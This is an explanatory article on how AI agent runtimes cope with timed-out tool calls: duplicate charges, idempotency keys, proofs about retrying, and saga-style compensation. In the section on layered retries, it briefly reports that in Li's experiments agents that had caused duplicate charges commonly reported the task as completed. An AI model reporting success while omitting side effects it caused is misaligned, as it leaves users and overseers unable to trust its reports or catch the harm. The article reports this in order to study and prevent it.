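# Unknown outcomes, retries and recovery when AI agents act over unreliable networks

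## What a timed-out action leaves unknown

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by operating other software, for example to look up a customer, change a database row or send a message. Almost all of these actions happen over a network. The software running the agent sends a request to a service on somebody else's computers, which should send back a reply. If no reply arrives, the action may or may not have happened, and the right next step depends on whether it did. Engineers who build distributed systems, which are programs on separate computers that work together by exchanging messages, have dealt with this problem for decades. AI agents face it too, and language models complicate it in ways that older software did not.

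Suppose a small firm asks its agent to create an invoice for $200, charge the customer's card and email a confirmation. The model only writes out the name of an operation and the values to use. A program around it turns that text into a network request, sends it, tracks the task's progress and returns the reply to the model. That program is the agent runtime (many developers say "harness"), and each operation the model can call is a tool. In the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting models to outside services, a tool has a name and a formal description of its inputs, and the model chooses which tool to call and when. A side effect is a lasting change that a tool call makes outside the agent. The firm's task has three: an invoice in the accounting system, a charge to the customer's card and an email in an inbox.

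The accounting service answers at once with invoice number 1041. The charge request gets no answer within thirty seconds, so the runtime stops waiting, which is called a timeout. The timeout records little more than how long the runtime waited. The charge now has an unknown outcome, meaning that nobody on the firm's side can tell whether the card was charged.

### What may have happened to the charge

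Leach, in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, written for the payment company Stripe, separates failures by when they happen. The client, which is the program making the request, may fail to connect, the call may break off while the server is working on it, or the work may succeed but the connection may break before the server can report back. If the client fails to connect, nothing can have run, so it can try again. A timeout after the request has been sent can result from several different sequences of events. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built simulated services that kept a hidden record of every effect and returned the same timeout message, byte for byte, whatever had happened.

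In the first history, the charge never ran because the network lost the request or the payment service crashed before charging the card. No money has moved, so the agent needs to send a second request to complete the task.

In another case, the service charged the card $200, but its reply was lost on the way back (a lost acknowledgement). A second request then charges the card another $200.

The charge may also still be in progress, stuck in a queue or on a slow machine, and go through after the runtime has stopped waiting. Such a late commit is the hardest case to handle, because an agent that looks up the customer's payments will find nothing, and the money leaves the card a minute later. Some requests are abandoned by design. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, says that Amazon's engineers pick an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%,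 and set the limit to the time within which 99.9% of requests finish, so one healthy request in a thousand runs past it.

Cancelling a timed-out request does not reliably settle whether the action happened. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a client whose request times out should cancel it and stop waiting. But the cancellation notice may reach the server after the work is done, and the server may ignore the notice if it cannot cancel that request. The client should ignore any reply that arrives after it cancels, so it may miss a reply that would have shown whether the action happened.

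An action may also be partly completed. This is unlikely when charging one card, but if the firm bills three customers in one batch, the service may charge the first and fail before charging the other two. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a batch update that changes some records and then returns an error. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) points out that a service can return HTTP 200, the web's code for success, even when it has applied only part of the work.

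An action may also have taken effect even when the server returns an explicit error. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to treat a request's outcome as indeterminate if it returns code 500, a general server error, because the operation may have had side effects before the error occurred.

In redelivery, the network or a message queue delivers one request twice. The payment service charges the card twice and returns an ordinary confirmation. The agent sees no timeout or error, so nothing prompts it to check.

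### Why neither repeating nor giving up is safe

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) describes three natural reactions to a lost reply: repeat the action, assume that it worked, or stop. Each is right in only some of the histories above. The table shows what each reaction leads to for the firm's charge when the repeat is sent as a plain new request.

| What happened | Agent repeats the charge | Agent gives up | Agent assumes success and sends the email |
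| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never executed | One charge | No charge | No charge, and the customer has a false confirmation |
| Executed, reply lost | Two charges | One charge, which the firm takes for none | Correct |
| Still in progress | Two charges | One charge, after the agent has stopped | Correct once the charge goes through |
| Batch of three, only the first card charged | Two charges on the first card, one on each of the others | Two customers not billed | Two false confirmations |

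The table has no row for redelivery because the damage happens before any decision. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a test of how models decide about retries, crosses actions with hidden states in much the same way for software tasks such as opening an issue or publishing a release. It pairs a lookup that finds nothing with three states that could explain it: the original request ended without effect, it is still running, or it took effect and the lookup is out of date. Repeating the request without protection creates a duplicate in the last two states, while stopping leaves the work undone in the first.

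This makes recovery hard to judge by results. An agent that blindly repeats the charge ends up with a clean record if it happens to be in the first row, but on the same evidence it could just as easily have billed the customer twice. An agent that never repeats anything will never cause a duplicate, but it will leave invoices unpaid. Liu and colleagues therefore consider a repeat justified only if there is proof that the first attempt has ended without effect and cannot take effect later, or if the service guarantees that the repeat will have no additional effect.

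The obvious compromise is a read-back, a query made after the failure to check whether the side effect occurred. This works well when only the acknowledgement was lost and the payment list is up to date, but not when the charge is still in progress. Li has proved that checking alone is not always enough. Many services also take time to update their lists and search results, so the first lookup may miss a payment that went through.

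Whether it is worse to repeat an action or leave it undone depends on the action. Charging a customer twice gives them reason to complain and probably means a refund. Sending an on-call engineer the same alert twice wastes a few seconds of their time, but failing to send it can be serious. A single rule for all timeouts will therefore suit some tools badly.

### At most once, at least once, exactly once

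The two crude policies correspond to two standard guarantees. A runtime that sends the charge once and never repeats it gives an at-most-once effect, meaning zero or one charge, as long as nothing in between delivers the request twice. A runtime that repeats the request until a confirmation arrives gives an at-least-once effect, meaning one or more charges, provided that the service eventually answers. The firm instead wants an exactly-once effect, where the card is charged once however many requests are sent.

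Li's definition of exactly-once success is strict and useful. Let *x* be the number of times the charge took effect during the whole task, including any charge later undone, and let *ℓ* be the number still standing at the end. The task succeeds if *ℓ* = 1 and the agent has damaged no unrelated records. It succeeds exactly once only if *x* is also no greater than 1. An agent that charges the card twice and refunds one charge ends with *ℓ* = 1 and *x* = 2. The final total is correct, but the customer was out of pocket for a time, and if the card was near its limit, the second charge may have blocked another purchase.

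An operation is idempotent if carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. Compensation is a later action, such as a refund, meant to cancel the consequences of an earlier one. An effect is irreversible if no available action can cancel it, as when the customer has already read an email.

Of the firm's three steps, setting invoice 1041 to "sent" is idempotent, because doing it again changes nothing. Creating the invoice and charging the card are not idempotent. On the web, the request method is a first clue to whether a request is idempotent. The IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, classes GET, PUT and DELETE as idempotent. It does not class POST, the usual method for creating something new, as idempotent. A service can make a POST safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier the client sends with the request so that the service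 carries it out only once, however many times it is sent. In Leach's example, which is a charge like the firm's, the client generates a unique ID for the operation and sends it with every attempt. If the first attempt already went through, the server returns the stored result.

Compensation can repair the present state of things, as Zhu and colleagues put it, but the original action still happened. Compensation is also another request over the same network, so it can time out too. If the firm's agent sends a refund and gets no response, it has two unknown outcomes instead of one.

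### What changes when the caller is a language model

In ordinary software, a retry runs the same code again with the same saved values. The tianpan.co engineering blog post *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* describes how an agent's retry differs. After a timeout, the model writes a new call based on a conversation that now includes the error message, rather than replaying a stored request. The first charge may have carried the note "Invoice 1041" and the second "Payment for invoice #1041". A person would recognise these as the same charge, but a service or runtime that detects duplicates by comparing request contents would treat them as two. If the runtime computes its idempotency key from those contents, the key changes too. Comparing contents can also mistake separate charges for duplicates, since a customer may really owe two charges of $20 whose requests look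 identical.

Some of this rewording is deliberate, because under the Model Context Protocol clients should pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry with adjusted parameters. This works well when the service rejected the request without acting on it, for example because a date was in the wrong format. But tool execution errors also include failures of the service itself. The service may have charged a customer before it failed, in which case the adjusted request may charge them again.

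A model can also repeat an action because its input no longer includes the record of the first attempt. A model's context window limits how much text it can take in, so on long tasks the runtime may cut or summarise the older parts. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposal for tool interfaces designed for AI agents, lists this truncation as a cause of repeated calls, along with timeouts and ambiguous observations.

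The model is seldom the only component that retries. A charge may pass through the payment company's client library, then the runtime, then the model, and each may have its own rule for handling failures. Amazon's AWS client library allows three attempts per request by default, counting the first, and AWS's *Retry behavior* lists network timeouts among the errors that the standard mode retries. The Model Context Protocol adds another retry. According to its *Key Changes* (2026), since July 2026 a client can no longer resume a broken response stream and must send the request again under a new request ID. The server must treat the break as a cancellation, but that doesn't undo a charge that has already gone through, and the new ID doesn't link the second request to the first.

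A person at the top of the stack may also retry an action. *Retrying HTTP Requests* (Nottingham, 2016) distinguishes automatic retries by software from retries by users, such as pressing "reload". The modern equivalent of pressing "reload" is the firm's bookkeeper asking the agent to bill the customer again after seeing no confirmation.

Retries multiply across layers. If the client library, the runtime and the model each allow three attempts, one intended charge can become 27 requests. Amazon Builders' Library describes a stack of five layers with three tries each, which puts 243 times the load on a failing database, and generally recommends retrying at a single point in the stack. That example concerns overload and assumes that every attempt fails. Without an idempotency key, even one automatic retry after a lost acknowledgement charges the customer twice, while the model receives a single,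 successful reply.

Idempotency keys prevent duplicate actions only if every layer that retries uses the same key. Stripe's client libraries can generate a key and reuse it for their own retries, but if the runtime calls the library again, the new call may carry a new key. Stripe therefore advises applications that retry across separate calls to generate a key themselves, save it and send it with every attempt.

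Mansoor and colleagues distinguish the response channel, what comes back to the agent, from the effect channel, what changes on the server. The model writes its final report from the response channel. If software below the model retries a request and charges the customer twice, the conversation still shows one request and one success. A report of "customer charged $200, confirmation sent" matches that conversation but omits the second charge. In Li's experiments, agents that had caused duplicates commonly reported the task as completed. A bookkeeper reading such a report has no reason to check the payment records.

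How often an agent faces an unknown outcome depends on the network, the services and the length of the task. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of writes (requests with side effects) end with an unknown outcome, independently of one another. A task with ten writes then has about a 9.6% chance of at least one unknown outcome (1 − 0.99^10), and a task with a hundred writes has a 63% chance. At 0.1%, the rate in Amazon's example of a timer setting, the ten-write task still has about a 1% chance. Real failures are not independent, because an outage tends to hit many requests together. For the same average rate, this means fewer affected tasks, but more tasks with several unknown outcomes to sort out at once.

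## What can be proved about retrying

A better runtime can prevent some duplicate charges, but no runtime can prevent them all without help from the service it calls. Several proofs show what that limit is. The oldest concerns two generals who want to attack at the same time.

### The two generals

In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) retell a puzzle that they credit to the computer scientist Jim Gray. Two divisions of an army camp on hilltops above a valley where the enemy waits. The divisions win if they attack together, but one that attacks alone loses, so neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour to cross and may get lost or be captured.

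General A sends a messenger to General B with the message "attack at dawn". A cannot tell whether the message arrived, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. Now B cannot tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A will not attack without it. A would have to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on.

No number of messages is enough. The proof is an induction on the number of messages that have arrived by the time of the attack. If none has arrived, B has never heard of the plan. Now suppose that *k* messages are too few but *k* + 1 are enough. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals attack together or not at all, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. So *k* messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

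The generals cannot be sure of attacking together even on a night when every messenger gets through, because they have to allow for the possibility that one was lost. Halpern and Moses explain this with the concept of common knowledge, which means that each general knows of the attack, knows that the other knows, knows that the other knows that he knows, and so on without end. A guaranteed joint attack requires all of these levels, and each message that arrives adds at most one.

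In the firm's task, the runtime sends the confirmation email and the payment service charges the card. Suppose the firm requires that by five o'clock either both have acted or neither has. Over a network that can lose any message, the only protocol that guarantees this is one in which neither ever acts. Sending more messages makes it more likely that the requirement is met but cannot guarantee it.

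The firm does not need to solve the generals' problem. The service can charge the card even if its confirmation might never reach the runtime, and the runtime can hold the email back until a confirmation arrives. In lecture notes for a university course on computer systems, Dahlin also calls the generals' problem impossible, then turns to a related problem that can be solved, at-least-once delivery. If the service also recognises repeated requests and ignores them, it charges the card exactly once, provided that the network eventually lets a request and a reply through. The runtime may go a long time without confirmation, but the service never charges the card twice.

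Lampson (1993), in *Reliable Messages and Connection Establishment*, points out that exactly-once delivery requires the receiver to change something in crash-proof storage for every message. Otherwise, after a restart, it cannot tell whether an arriving message is new or one it has already acted on. In the simplest protocol Lampson describes, the sender tags each message with a fresh identifier and repeats it until it receives an acknowledgement. The receiver acts on each message once, records its identifier in permanent storage, and acknowledges any further copies without acting on them. Queuing systems commonly work this way. A receiver that skips the storage step to save time must either act on some messages twice or lose some when it crashes.

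### What a remote call promises

*Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (Birrell and Nelson, 1984) describes a system at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto that let a program run a procedure on another computer almost as if the procedure were local. If the call returns, the procedure has run exactly once. If there is a crash or a communication failure, the procedure has run either once or not at all, and the caller gets an error that does not show which.

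Birrell and Nelson's system prevents a call from running twice by attaching an identifier made up of the calling machine, the calling process and a sequence number that only increases. Because a process makes one remote call at a time, the server needs to keep only the latest number from each process and can discard any call whose number is not higher. The server can delete that number too once the process has been idle long enough that no repeated packet can still be in transit, and they suggest waiting five minutes.

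Unlike an agent runtime, their system has no time limit on calls. The caller keeps waiting as long as the other machine responds to occasional probes, because local procedure calls have no time limit either. A runtime that gives up after thirty seconds turns some calls that would have returned into unknown outcomes. For this reason, Lampson treats a timeout as a kind of crash. The protocol stops and reports failure, although the message may have arrived or may still arrive.

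Oracle's *ONC+ Developer's Guide* describes at-least-once remote calls, whose procedures should be idempotent, meaning that running them again has no further effect. If the procedure that charges the firm's customer is not idempotent, one such call could charge the customer several times, whereas Birrell and Nelson's rules limit it to at most one charge.

Even Birrell and Nelson's guarantee covers only a single call. If the program receives the error and calls again, the new call has a higher sequence number, and the server runs it as new work.

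### Why the network cannot remove every duplicate

A more reliable network would not close that gap. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argue in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that a network cannot fully provide certain functions by itself, because doing them correctly takes knowledge that only the applications at the two ends have. A partial version inside the network may still be useful, but only to improve performance.

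"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file between two computers as its main example. The network can check every packet, but the file can also be damaged on a disk or in a computer's memory. The receiving program therefore has to read the finished copy back from its disk, compute a checksum and compare it with the original's. At M.I.T., programmers relied on a network that checked packets on each hop between gateways. One gateway had a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes as it copied data internally, where the network didn't check for errors. Over time the fault corrupted source files of an operating system, and the files' owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

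Saltzer and colleagues make the same argument about acknowledgements. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, notified the sender whenever it delivered a message. These notices were of little use to applications because they didn't show whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. Similarly, if a payment service replies only "request received", the firm still doesn't know whether the charge went through.

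Duplicates have the same problem. A network can filter out copies it made itself, but an application's retry looks to it like a new message. Saltzer and colleagues give the example of a user who gets no response from a remote computer and starts a second login. The firm's bookkeeper does much the same by asking the agent to bill the customer again. Only software that records both requests as belonging to invoice 1041 can connect them. This is a good reason to create the idempotency key where the firm decides to make the charge, not in a lower-level library that handles each request separately.

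Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline rather than an absolute rule. They note that banks audit their accounts anyway and that an audit also catches errors from the underlying software, so a cheap method that makes such errors rare may be better than an expensive one that eliminates them. The firm's monthly reconciliation would catch a double charge, but only after the customer had paid twice. Moors's *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* emphasises trust as a criterion for deciding where to put a function. Here the firm does not run the payment service, so it has to trust the service to recognise the key.

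### Why checking first is not enough

Li has proved that if the service offers no key, a runtime cannot reliably avoid duplicate charges by checking the payment list before it retries when the original request may still be on its way.

Li's first proposition concerns a write that is not idempotent, has no key, and times out at time *t*₀. The request may never execute, or it may execute late, at *t*₀ + *δ*. The payment list may also lag, so that a charge shows up only *λ* seconds after it happens. The runtime can follow any policy, including a random one, whose actions depend only on what the runtime observes. According to the proposition, if the policy is certain to complete the task within time *T* when the request never executes, then it is certain to create a duplicate whenever the request executes late with *δ* > *T* + *λ*.

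In the world where the original request never executes, only a new request can complete the task, so the policy must send one by *t*₀ + *T*. Until the original charge appears in the list, the runtime observes the same things in both worlds, so it sends the new request in the late world too. The original then executes, and the customer pays twice.

Suppose the payment list is always up to date (*λ* = 0), the runtime retries 20 seconds after the timeout, and the original request, if it is still on its way, arrives at 90 seconds.

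| Seconds after the timeout | What the runtime does and sees | Charges if the original never runs | Charges if the original is late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gives up waiting | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | Reads the payment list and finds it empty | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | Sends a new request and gets a confirmation | 1 | 1 |
| 90 | Has already moved on to the email | 1 | 2 |

The runtime checked the list before it repeated the charge, and the list was accurate at the time. A more capable model would not have helped, because everything it could observe at 20 seconds was the same in both cases.

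Li's condition on *δ* is stricter than the proof needs. A retry creates a duplicate whenever the runtime sends it before the original becomes visible at *δ* + *λ*. Suppose the payment list lags by 60 seconds and a charge takes effect at 90 seconds, so it stays hidden until 150. A runtime that waits 120 seconds, reads the list and then retries will charge the customer twice.

Retrying only some of the time does not solve the problem either. By the same reasoning, a policy that completes the task by time *T* with probability *p* when the original never runs will create a duplicate with probability at least *p* when the original runs late enough. If the runtime retries with probability 1/2 after an empty read, half of the lost charges are never made and half of the late ones are made twice. A runtime that never retries avoids these duplicates but never recovers a lost charge.

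### Waiting for a known bound

Checking becomes safe again if the runtime knows the longest time, *Δ*, that a request can remain in progress after the timeout. The runtime waits until *t*₀ + *Δ* + *λ* and then reads the list. By then, any charge the request caused is visible, so an empty list means a retry is safe.

In the example, a bound of 120 seconds is enough. The runtime reads the list 120 seconds after the timeout, finds the charge that went through at 90 seconds and does not retry. With an assumed bound of 60 seconds, it would read the list at 60 seconds, find nothing and charge the customer again.

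The wait has to cover both the delay before the email is sent and the lag before the sent-mail folder shows it. Suppose the request to send a confirmation email times out, the email service sends it 90 seconds later, and the folder lags by 120 seconds. An agent that waits only for the documented lag, as some did in Li's experiments, checks at 120 seconds and finds nothing. The email appears in the folder at 210 seconds, and an agent that knew sending could take up to 90 seconds would have waited until then.

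This takes *Δ* + *λ* for every uncertain write, which is tolerable if the bound is a minute or two. However, few services publish a bound, and some delays are very long. Li also models delays that spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 40 seconds and two hours. In that model, a five-minute bound covers about 39% of delays, a one-hour bound covers about 87%, and covering all of them requires a two-hour bound.

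If the assumed bound is too short, the runtime creates the duplicate that waiting was meant to prevent. Lampson describes a protocol that avoids this by having the receiver enforce the time limit. The sender stamps each message with the time on its own clock. The receiver accepts only messages with stamps later than the last one it accepted, and it can refuse messages older than the maximum delivery time plus an allowance for differences between the clocks. If the network takes longer than expected, the receiver may discard a good message, but it never accepts the same one twice.

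A payment service could similarly refuse any request that arrives after an expiry time. This would limit how late the charge could start, but the firm would still need to know how long the service can take to finish a request it has accepted.

### Repeating with the same key

An idempotency key lets the runtime retry without first finding out what happened. Li's second proposition assumes that the service executes each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original outcome, and that a batch interrupted under a key resumes where it stopped. Under these assumptions, a runtime that repeats the request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement gets an exactly-once effect in all five of Li's states: the request never executed, it executed but the reply was lost, it is still in progress, it partly completed, or it reached the service twice.

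Every copy of the request carries the same key, including a late original and a copy that the network made, so at most one execution can have an effect. Repeating the request until an acknowledgement arrives ensures that at least one does.

In the example, the retry at 20 seconds charges the card. The original request arrives at 90 seconds with the same key, so the service returns the stored result without charging again. If the original had arrived on time and only the reply had been lost, the retry would have fetched the stored result. If the request had covered three customers and the service had charged only one, the retry would have charged the other two.

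The first request has to include the key, because a key that the runtime adds only when it retries doesn't protect an original sent without one. This matters most for redelivery, where the runtime has no reason to retry and so would never add the key.

A key doesn't solve the generals' problem either. If the network stays down, or the runtime reaches a deadline and stops, the runtime may never receive a reply showing whether the charge went through. The key ensures at most one charge, but to guarantee that one happens, the runtime must keep trying until a request and its reply get through.

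### When a retry is justified

Liu and colleagues put both ways of making a retry safe into a single rule:

AdmitRetry(*a*; *o*, *c*) = ProtectedReplay(*a*, *c*) ∨ ∀*w* ∈ *W*(*o*, *c*) [Terminal(*w*) ∧ EffectFree(*w*)]

Here *a* is the retry the agent proposes, including any key it would send. The observation *o* is what the agent has seen, such as a timeout and an empty list. The contract *c* is what the service guarantees about its lookups and keys. *W*(*o*, *c*) is the set of world states that fit both. In words, the agent may retry if a valid key protects the repeat, or if the original attempt has finished and had no effect in every state in *W*(*o*, *c*).

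If a lookup for the firm's charge returns an empty list that might be out of date, the request may still be running or may already have succeeded, and either possibility rules out a retry without a key. An empty list rules out both possibilities if the runtime has first waited for a known maximum delay. A better lookup can also rule them out, if the service offers one. In Liu and colleagues' simulator, one kind of lookup reads the operation's internal status and reports "not executed" only when the attempt has ended and can no longer take effect. This doesn't contradict Li's first proposition, which assumes that reads look the same whether the original request is dead or still running.

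The rule applies only when *W* contains at least one state. Contradictory evidence leaves *W* empty, and a statement about "every state" in an empty set is automatically true, so the rule would otherwise permit any retry. Liu and colleagues require the caller to reject the inconsistency in that case.

The rule forbids an unprotected retry if there is any chance, however small, that the first attempt took effect or still will. That suits charges, but it is too strict for something like an alert to an on-call engineer, where a duplicate does little harm. If there is a 2% chance that the alert went out or still will, sending it again is clearly better. Liu and colleagues wrote the rule for tasks that require exactly one effect, so a runtime must be able to identify which of its tools perform such tasks.

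### When a key fails to protect

Li's second proposition assumes that the service never executes a key twice, however much time has passed. In practice, services keep keys for a limited time. Liu and colleagues' simulated service is supposed to keep them for 24 hours, but every retry in their tests comes within 30 seconds and the simulator never deletes a key, so they did not test expiry. If the firm's runtime crashes on Friday evening and retries the charge on Monday morning with the right key, a service with a 24-hour limit will treat the charge as new.

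Keys therefore need a time bound too, but it is much easier to meet. Without a key, a runtime that relies on waiting must wait longer than the slowest possible request before it acts. With a key, it can retry at once, as long as the service stores the key until the last copy of the request has arrived. Birrell and Nelson based their five minutes on the same reasoning. Storing a key for a day is more than enough for a request that is 90 seconds late, but not for a workflow that waits over a weekend for approval.

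The content of the request must not change either. Li's simulated billing service, which follows Stripe's rules, rejects a request that reuses a known key with different parameters, such as a payment note the model has reworded on its second attempt. This prevents a duplicate, but the firm still doesn't know what happened to the first charge. The runtime should save the original request and resend it unchanged, rather than ask the model to write a new one.

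A key can also cause an omission. If the runtime gives the same key to two charges that the customer owes, the service treats the second as a repeat and never makes it. The runtime needs one key for each charge the firm intends.

Only the service can meet some of the conditions for safe retries. It has to claim the key and check for earlier uses in a single step. If it checks first and records the key only after charging, a retry that arrives while the original is still running finds no record, and both requests charge the card. If the service charges the card and crashes before saving the key, it has no record of the charge when it restarts, and it runs the retry as new. If it saves the key first and crashes before charging, it may answer the retry as though the charge had gone through. The service therefore has to save the key and the charge together, which is possible when both are entries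 in one database. But when it has to ask a card network to move the money, it becomes a caller itself. If that network does not recognise repeats, the service, like the firm, has no safe way to resend a charge that has timed out.

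## What can be proved about undoing

An agent may be unable to finish a task even when its runtime has a record of what happened to every request. If it has booked a flight and a hotel for a business trip and then finds that no rental cars are left, it has to arrange the trip some other way or undo the bookings. How completely it can undo them depends on what the services allow and on what other people have done in the meantime.

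A single database can undo its own changes perfectly. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a transaction as a group of changes that either all take effect or leave no effect. The database logs the old value of each record it changes and locks the record so that other transactions cannot read the new value yet. If the transaction fails, the database restores the old values from the log, which is called a rollback, and to everyone else it looks as if the transaction never ran.

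Once a transaction commits, it cannot be rolled back. The only way to correct its changes is to run another transaction, which Gray calls a compensating transaction. Bookkeepers likewise correct a mistake with a new entry and leave the old one in the books.

Gray uses a travel agent to show where ordinary transactions stop working. Each booking is a complete transaction with an airline or a hotel, and the travel agent cannot undo it alone. Treating the whole trip as one transaction would mean locking seats and rooms for days or weeks. Long transactions also cause more deadlocks, in which two transactions each wait for a record that the other has locked. Gray cites an estimate that deadlocks increase with the fourth power of transaction size, so doubling the size would make them 16 times as frequent.

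### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long task into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ. Each step is a transaction that commits on its own, and other tasks can run between the steps. Every step except the last has a compensation, so the compensations are *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ₋₁. The last step needs none, because the saga is complete once it commits. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

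*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

*T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁, for some *j* from 0 to *n* − 1

In the second sequence, step *j* + 1 fails and the database rolls it back. The system then performs backward recovery, compensating for the completed steps, starting with the most recent. In forward recovery, the system saves its progress and repeats the failed step until it succeeds. Pure forward recovery needs no compensations, but it works only if every step can eventually succeed.

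A saga is atomic only if a step that has been compensated for counts as one that never happened. Gray pointed out that tasks built this way lack atomicity, because others can see a step's effects before the system compensates for it. DevPath's later course page *Long-Lived Transactions and Sagas* describes a saga as atomic because either all of its steps succeed or none do.

### A trip that fails at the car

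Suppose the firm's agent books a trip for an employee. It books a $400 flight, which the airline refunds in full if cancelled, and a $300 hotel, which charges $60 for a cancellation. It emails the employee that the trip is confirmed, then tries to book a car for $150, but the rental company has none left. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same failure to motivate a prototype runtime. The cancellation fee and the email come from a similar example in *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026).

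With backward recovery, the agent sends a correction, cancels the hotel and cancels the flight.

| Step | Compensation | What it restores | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight, $400 | Cancel the ticket | $400, and the airline can sell the seat again | A charge and a refund on the card statement |
| Hotel, $300 | Cancel the room | $240, and the hotel can sell the room again | The $60 fee, and any guest the hotel turned away in the meantime |
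| Confirmation email | Send a correction | Nothing, though the employee now has the right information | Whatever the employee did after reading the first email |
| Car, $150 | None, because the booking failed | Nothing to restore | No effect |

The firm paid $700 and gets $640 back. It may have lost more than the $60, because the employee may have read the first email and bought a non-refundable theatre ticket for the evening of the trip. The agent has no record of that purchase, so no compensation in its plan covers it.

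Forward recovery could be cheaper here. In *A Multidatabase Transaction Model for InterBase*, Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues designed transactions that tolerate a failed step by using another system that can do the same job. If a second rental company has a car for $190, the firm pays $40 more than it planned, which is less than the hotel's fee. The employee still gets the trip, and the confirmation email remains correct. But the agent needs permission to spend the extra $40 and a fallback in case the second company has no cars either.

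### When compensation leaves no trace

Colombo and Pace, in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, define a rollback as a perfect reversal that leaves no evidence of the original action or its reversal, whereas a compensation leaves evidence of both.

Undoing an action is harder when other people have acted on the intermediate state. Suppose the hotel has ten free rooms. The agent books one, leaving nine, and another guest books one, leaving eight. If the agent's cancellation restored the old value of ten, it would erase the other guest's booking. The cancellation has to add one room to the current number instead, which gives nine, the same number as if the agent had never booked.

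Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, work out when this succeeds. Let *T* be the original action, *C* its compensation, and *D* everything that other transactions did after seeing the effects of *T*. The compensation leaves no trace if running *T*, *D* and *C* in that order produces a state that the other transactions could have reached on their own. Two conditions are the core of the proof. Running *C* immediately after *T* must cancel it exactly, and the operations in *C* must commute with those in *D*, meaning that their order makes no difference to the result. The proof then moves *C* forward until it is next to *T*, and the two cancel out:

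*T*, *D*, *C* = *T*, *C*, *D* = *D*

The other transactions must also do the same things whether or not they see the effects of *T*. The second guest books a room either way when ten rooms are free, but this condition fails when only one is free.

| | Agent books and later cancels | Agent never books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free rooms at the start | 1 | 1 |
| After the agent books | 0 | 1 |
| After the second guest tries to book | 0, guest turned away | 0, guest has the room |
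| After the agent cancels | 1 | 0 |

The cancellation restored the number of free rooms, but the second guest is staying elsewhere and the hotel has an empty room. "Book a room if one is free" does not commute with "add a free room" when no rooms are left. The $60 fee violates the other condition, because a booking followed immediately by a cancellation costs the firm $60 even if nobody else looked at the hotel's records. No compensation cancels the email.

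Korth and colleagues also allow weaker standards, under which the final state only has to be acceptable, as defined by the application. The hotel might require that bookings never exceed rooms, and the cancellation meets that requirement even though a guest was turned away. Any of these conditions is hard for an agent runtime to check because it cannot observe what the hotel's other customers did. In practice, the hotel has to design a cancellation that meets them, and the runtime has to rely on it.

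### When a compensation fails

A saga that has started to compensate must be able to finish compensating. If the airline refunds the ticket but the hotel's cancellation fails, the firm still has a room but no flight. The runtime therefore has to repeat a failed compensation until it succeeds, so the compensation should be idempotent. "Cancel booking 5521" is usually safe to repeat, while repeating "refund $240" may pay the firm twice. Gray sets the same requirement for database undo operations, which must change nothing if the undo has already happened.

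Some compensations never succeed. The hotel may refuse cancellations after six in the evening, and the agent may discover at seven that the car is missing. Gray's last resort is to send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". Colombo and Pace likewise have a human operator step in when a compensation fails.

The two saga sequences assume that the system knows which steps committed. Suppose instead that the request for the car times out, so the runtime cannot tell whether the car was booked. If it was, the saga is complete. If it was not, the runtime should try again or compensate. Cancelling the car as a precaution is not safe, because the cancellation may reach the rental company before the delayed booking does. The company would then find nothing to cancel, report this to the runtime, and book the car when the original request arrived.

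A service can close this gap if the client chooses the booking reference in advance. When a cancellation arrives for an unknown reference, the service records the cancellation and refuses any later booking with that reference. Unless the service guarantees this, the runtime again has to wait out a known maximum delay.

### The order of compensations

The same algebra explains why compensations should run in reverse order. In the sequence *T*₁, *T*₂, *C*₂, *C*₁, the middle pair cancels, leaving *T*₁ next to *C*₁, so they cancel too. If the compensations run in the original order instead, as in *T*₁, *T*₂, *C*₁, *C*₂, nothing cancels unless *C*₁ commutes with *T*₂ or with *C*₂. Reverse order is therefore the safe choice when the runtime has no information about which steps depend on each other.

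Colombo and Pace illustrate the dependence with an online bookshop. The shop removes a book from its stock count, packs it while charging the customer, and then arranges a courier. If no courier is available, the shop refunds the customer and unpacks the book before adding it back to the count. If it increased the count first and the unpacking failed, it could sell a book that was still sealed in a parcel.

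The refund and the unpacking do not depend on each other, so the shop can do them in parallel. Some of the formal models that Colombo and Pace survey run all compensations in parallel, some run them strictly in reverse order, some mirror the original mix of parallel and sequential steps, and some leave the order to the programmer. Colombo and Pace find no order that is generally preferred.

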